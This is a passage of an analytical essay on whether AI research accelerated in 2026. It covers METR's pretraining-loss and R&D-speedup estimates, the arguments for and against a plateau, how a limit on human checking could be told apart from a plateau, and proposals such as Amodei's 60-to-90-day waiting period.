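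Most of the recent improvement in pretraining loss came suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, fits two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

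The acceleration may be partly a catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, around March 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. The dates fit this explanation. Spread evenly over the time since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 comes to about 0.04 a year, which is about twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times.

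Problems with the measurement may also exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4o split text into different pieces than GPT-4 did, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the later models could look worse than they were. This would make earlier progress look too slow and the acceleration too large. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

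Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that this mattered little for models anyone can download, whose losses on code and on ordinary web text were closely related.

Some evidence of rapid progress comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing the company's own loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on that record, describes a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased model from November. That model also scored well above Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, on the company's measure of general capability, and OpenAI's catch-up can't explain that result.

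### How much faster has Anthropic's research become?

Pretraining loss measures how good a model is at one task, not how much AI helped to build it. METR tried to measure that help at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on models, chips, staff and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

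METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen only 20% without AI, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace rose only 10%, the same share means AI sped up progress by about 8%. These figures leave out any help that Anthropic already had from AI before October 2025.

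Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced in August that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two.

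The assessment is evidence against a net slowdown in AI research today. The result already reflects any time employees spent reviewing AI-written code, because slow reviews would have delayed better models. Checking may still have reduced the gain, but METR's estimate doesn't separate code review from other work. AI companies could find out whether it did by recording how long each change waits for approval and how many reviewers it needs.

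METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. But a single doubling of the pace is compatible with the sceptical view. In 2023 Davidson described an extreme version of this view, in which bottlenecks would keep AI from ever making AI research more than two or three times as fast. Only a pace well above three times the old one would rule out that version.

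Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to check. Progress may have sped up less on work that only an expert can judge. A take-off would need progress on both kinds of work, unless AI could improve itself mainly through work that computers can check.

### Do these figures rule out a plateau?

People who expect a plateau usually argue that AI companies will run out of good data or computing power, or that each improvement will be harder to find than the last. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then began to fall quickly. Someone could easily have mistaken that pause for a plateau.

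Capability kept rising during the pause because companies improved the later stages of training. Ivanov compared 19 downloadable models and estimated that capability rose 52% as fast among models with equal pretraining loss as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave similarly, a complete halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve the growth in capability. Epoch AI's capability index also shows no sign of levelling off up to March 2026. The leading models' score rose from about 145 to 159 in a year.

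The argument from data is that companies have already used most of the good text people have written. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with publicly known methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

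That result can support either side. Companies may be able to keep finding better ways to choose and clean data, so a shortage of new text need not stop progress. But if progress depends mainly on data, it could slow sharply once companies run out of such improvements. Each experiment used at most 10^19 calculations, so the results may also understate the benefit of design changes that work best in large models.

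Each new generation of AI could require too much computing power to train. Anthropic's recent experience weakens this argument. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, which is less than people outside the company had often assumed. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a shortage could slow progress even if the final training run needed little computing power.

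Diminishing returns are the most durable argument, because the feedback model already includes them. Any β above zero makes improvements harder to find, and a year of rapid progress can't show how much harder they will get. Raschka reads OpenAI's record as evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but would still like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI found better methods or simply used more chips. The figures show that a plateau had not begun by November 2026, but they don't rule out a later one.

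### How to tell a plateau from a checking limit

If AI progress does slow, the right remedy will depend on the cause. In the feedback model, a fixed limit on checking never stops progress. If β is 0.5, for example, the quality of AI software eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A few years of such slow growth might look like a plateau on a graph, but other observations would distinguish a checking limit from a real plateau, and both from a shortage of chips for experiments.

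| What to observe | Capability plateau | Checking limit | Shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the newest models, including unreleased ones | Level off | Keep rising, but more slowly | Keep rising, but more slowly |
| Work that is waiting | No unusual backlog | Finished results wait for reviewers | Planned experiments wait for chips |
| Effect of more reviewers or better checking tools | Little | Progress speeds up | Little |
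| Effect of more chips | Little | Little | Progress speeds up |
| Work that computers can check, compared with other work | Both level off | Pulls ahead | No clear difference |

The comparison in the last row is the easiest for outsiders to make, but it isn't conclusive. AI already does better on tests with clear answers than on Epoch AI's own work, which is consistent with checking limiting progress. But companies also train models heavily on tasks with clear answers, so the gap would exist even if reviewers had plenty of time.

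The best test would be for a company to randomly give some research teams twice as many reviewers and others twice as many chips, then count the proven improvements each team made over the next few months. If neither group did better than teams that got nothing extra, the company would have to look for another cause, possibly that improvements were running out.

### A delay chosen for safety

Companies might also slow AI research deliberately. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that capability should grow more slowly so that work to prevent risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposes laws under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow down a nuclear reactor. Anthropic, which Amodei runs,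 has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A wait before using each new model would probably delay AI less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such a wait to the AI Futures Project's model of AI take-off. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, the wait would not make AI research slower than it was without AI.

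Critics of the plan think it is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even a full 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

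A fixed wait differs from a shortage of checking because hiring more reviewers would not shorten it. If a fixed wait slowed AI progress, the slowdown would not be evidence about whether scientists can keep up with AI's output.

Pachocki's proposal would tie the delay to checking more closely. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic has objected, Lorica reports, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. But if the limits worked, the length of each delay would depend on how quickly people learned to check AI's behaviour, and better tools would shorten it.
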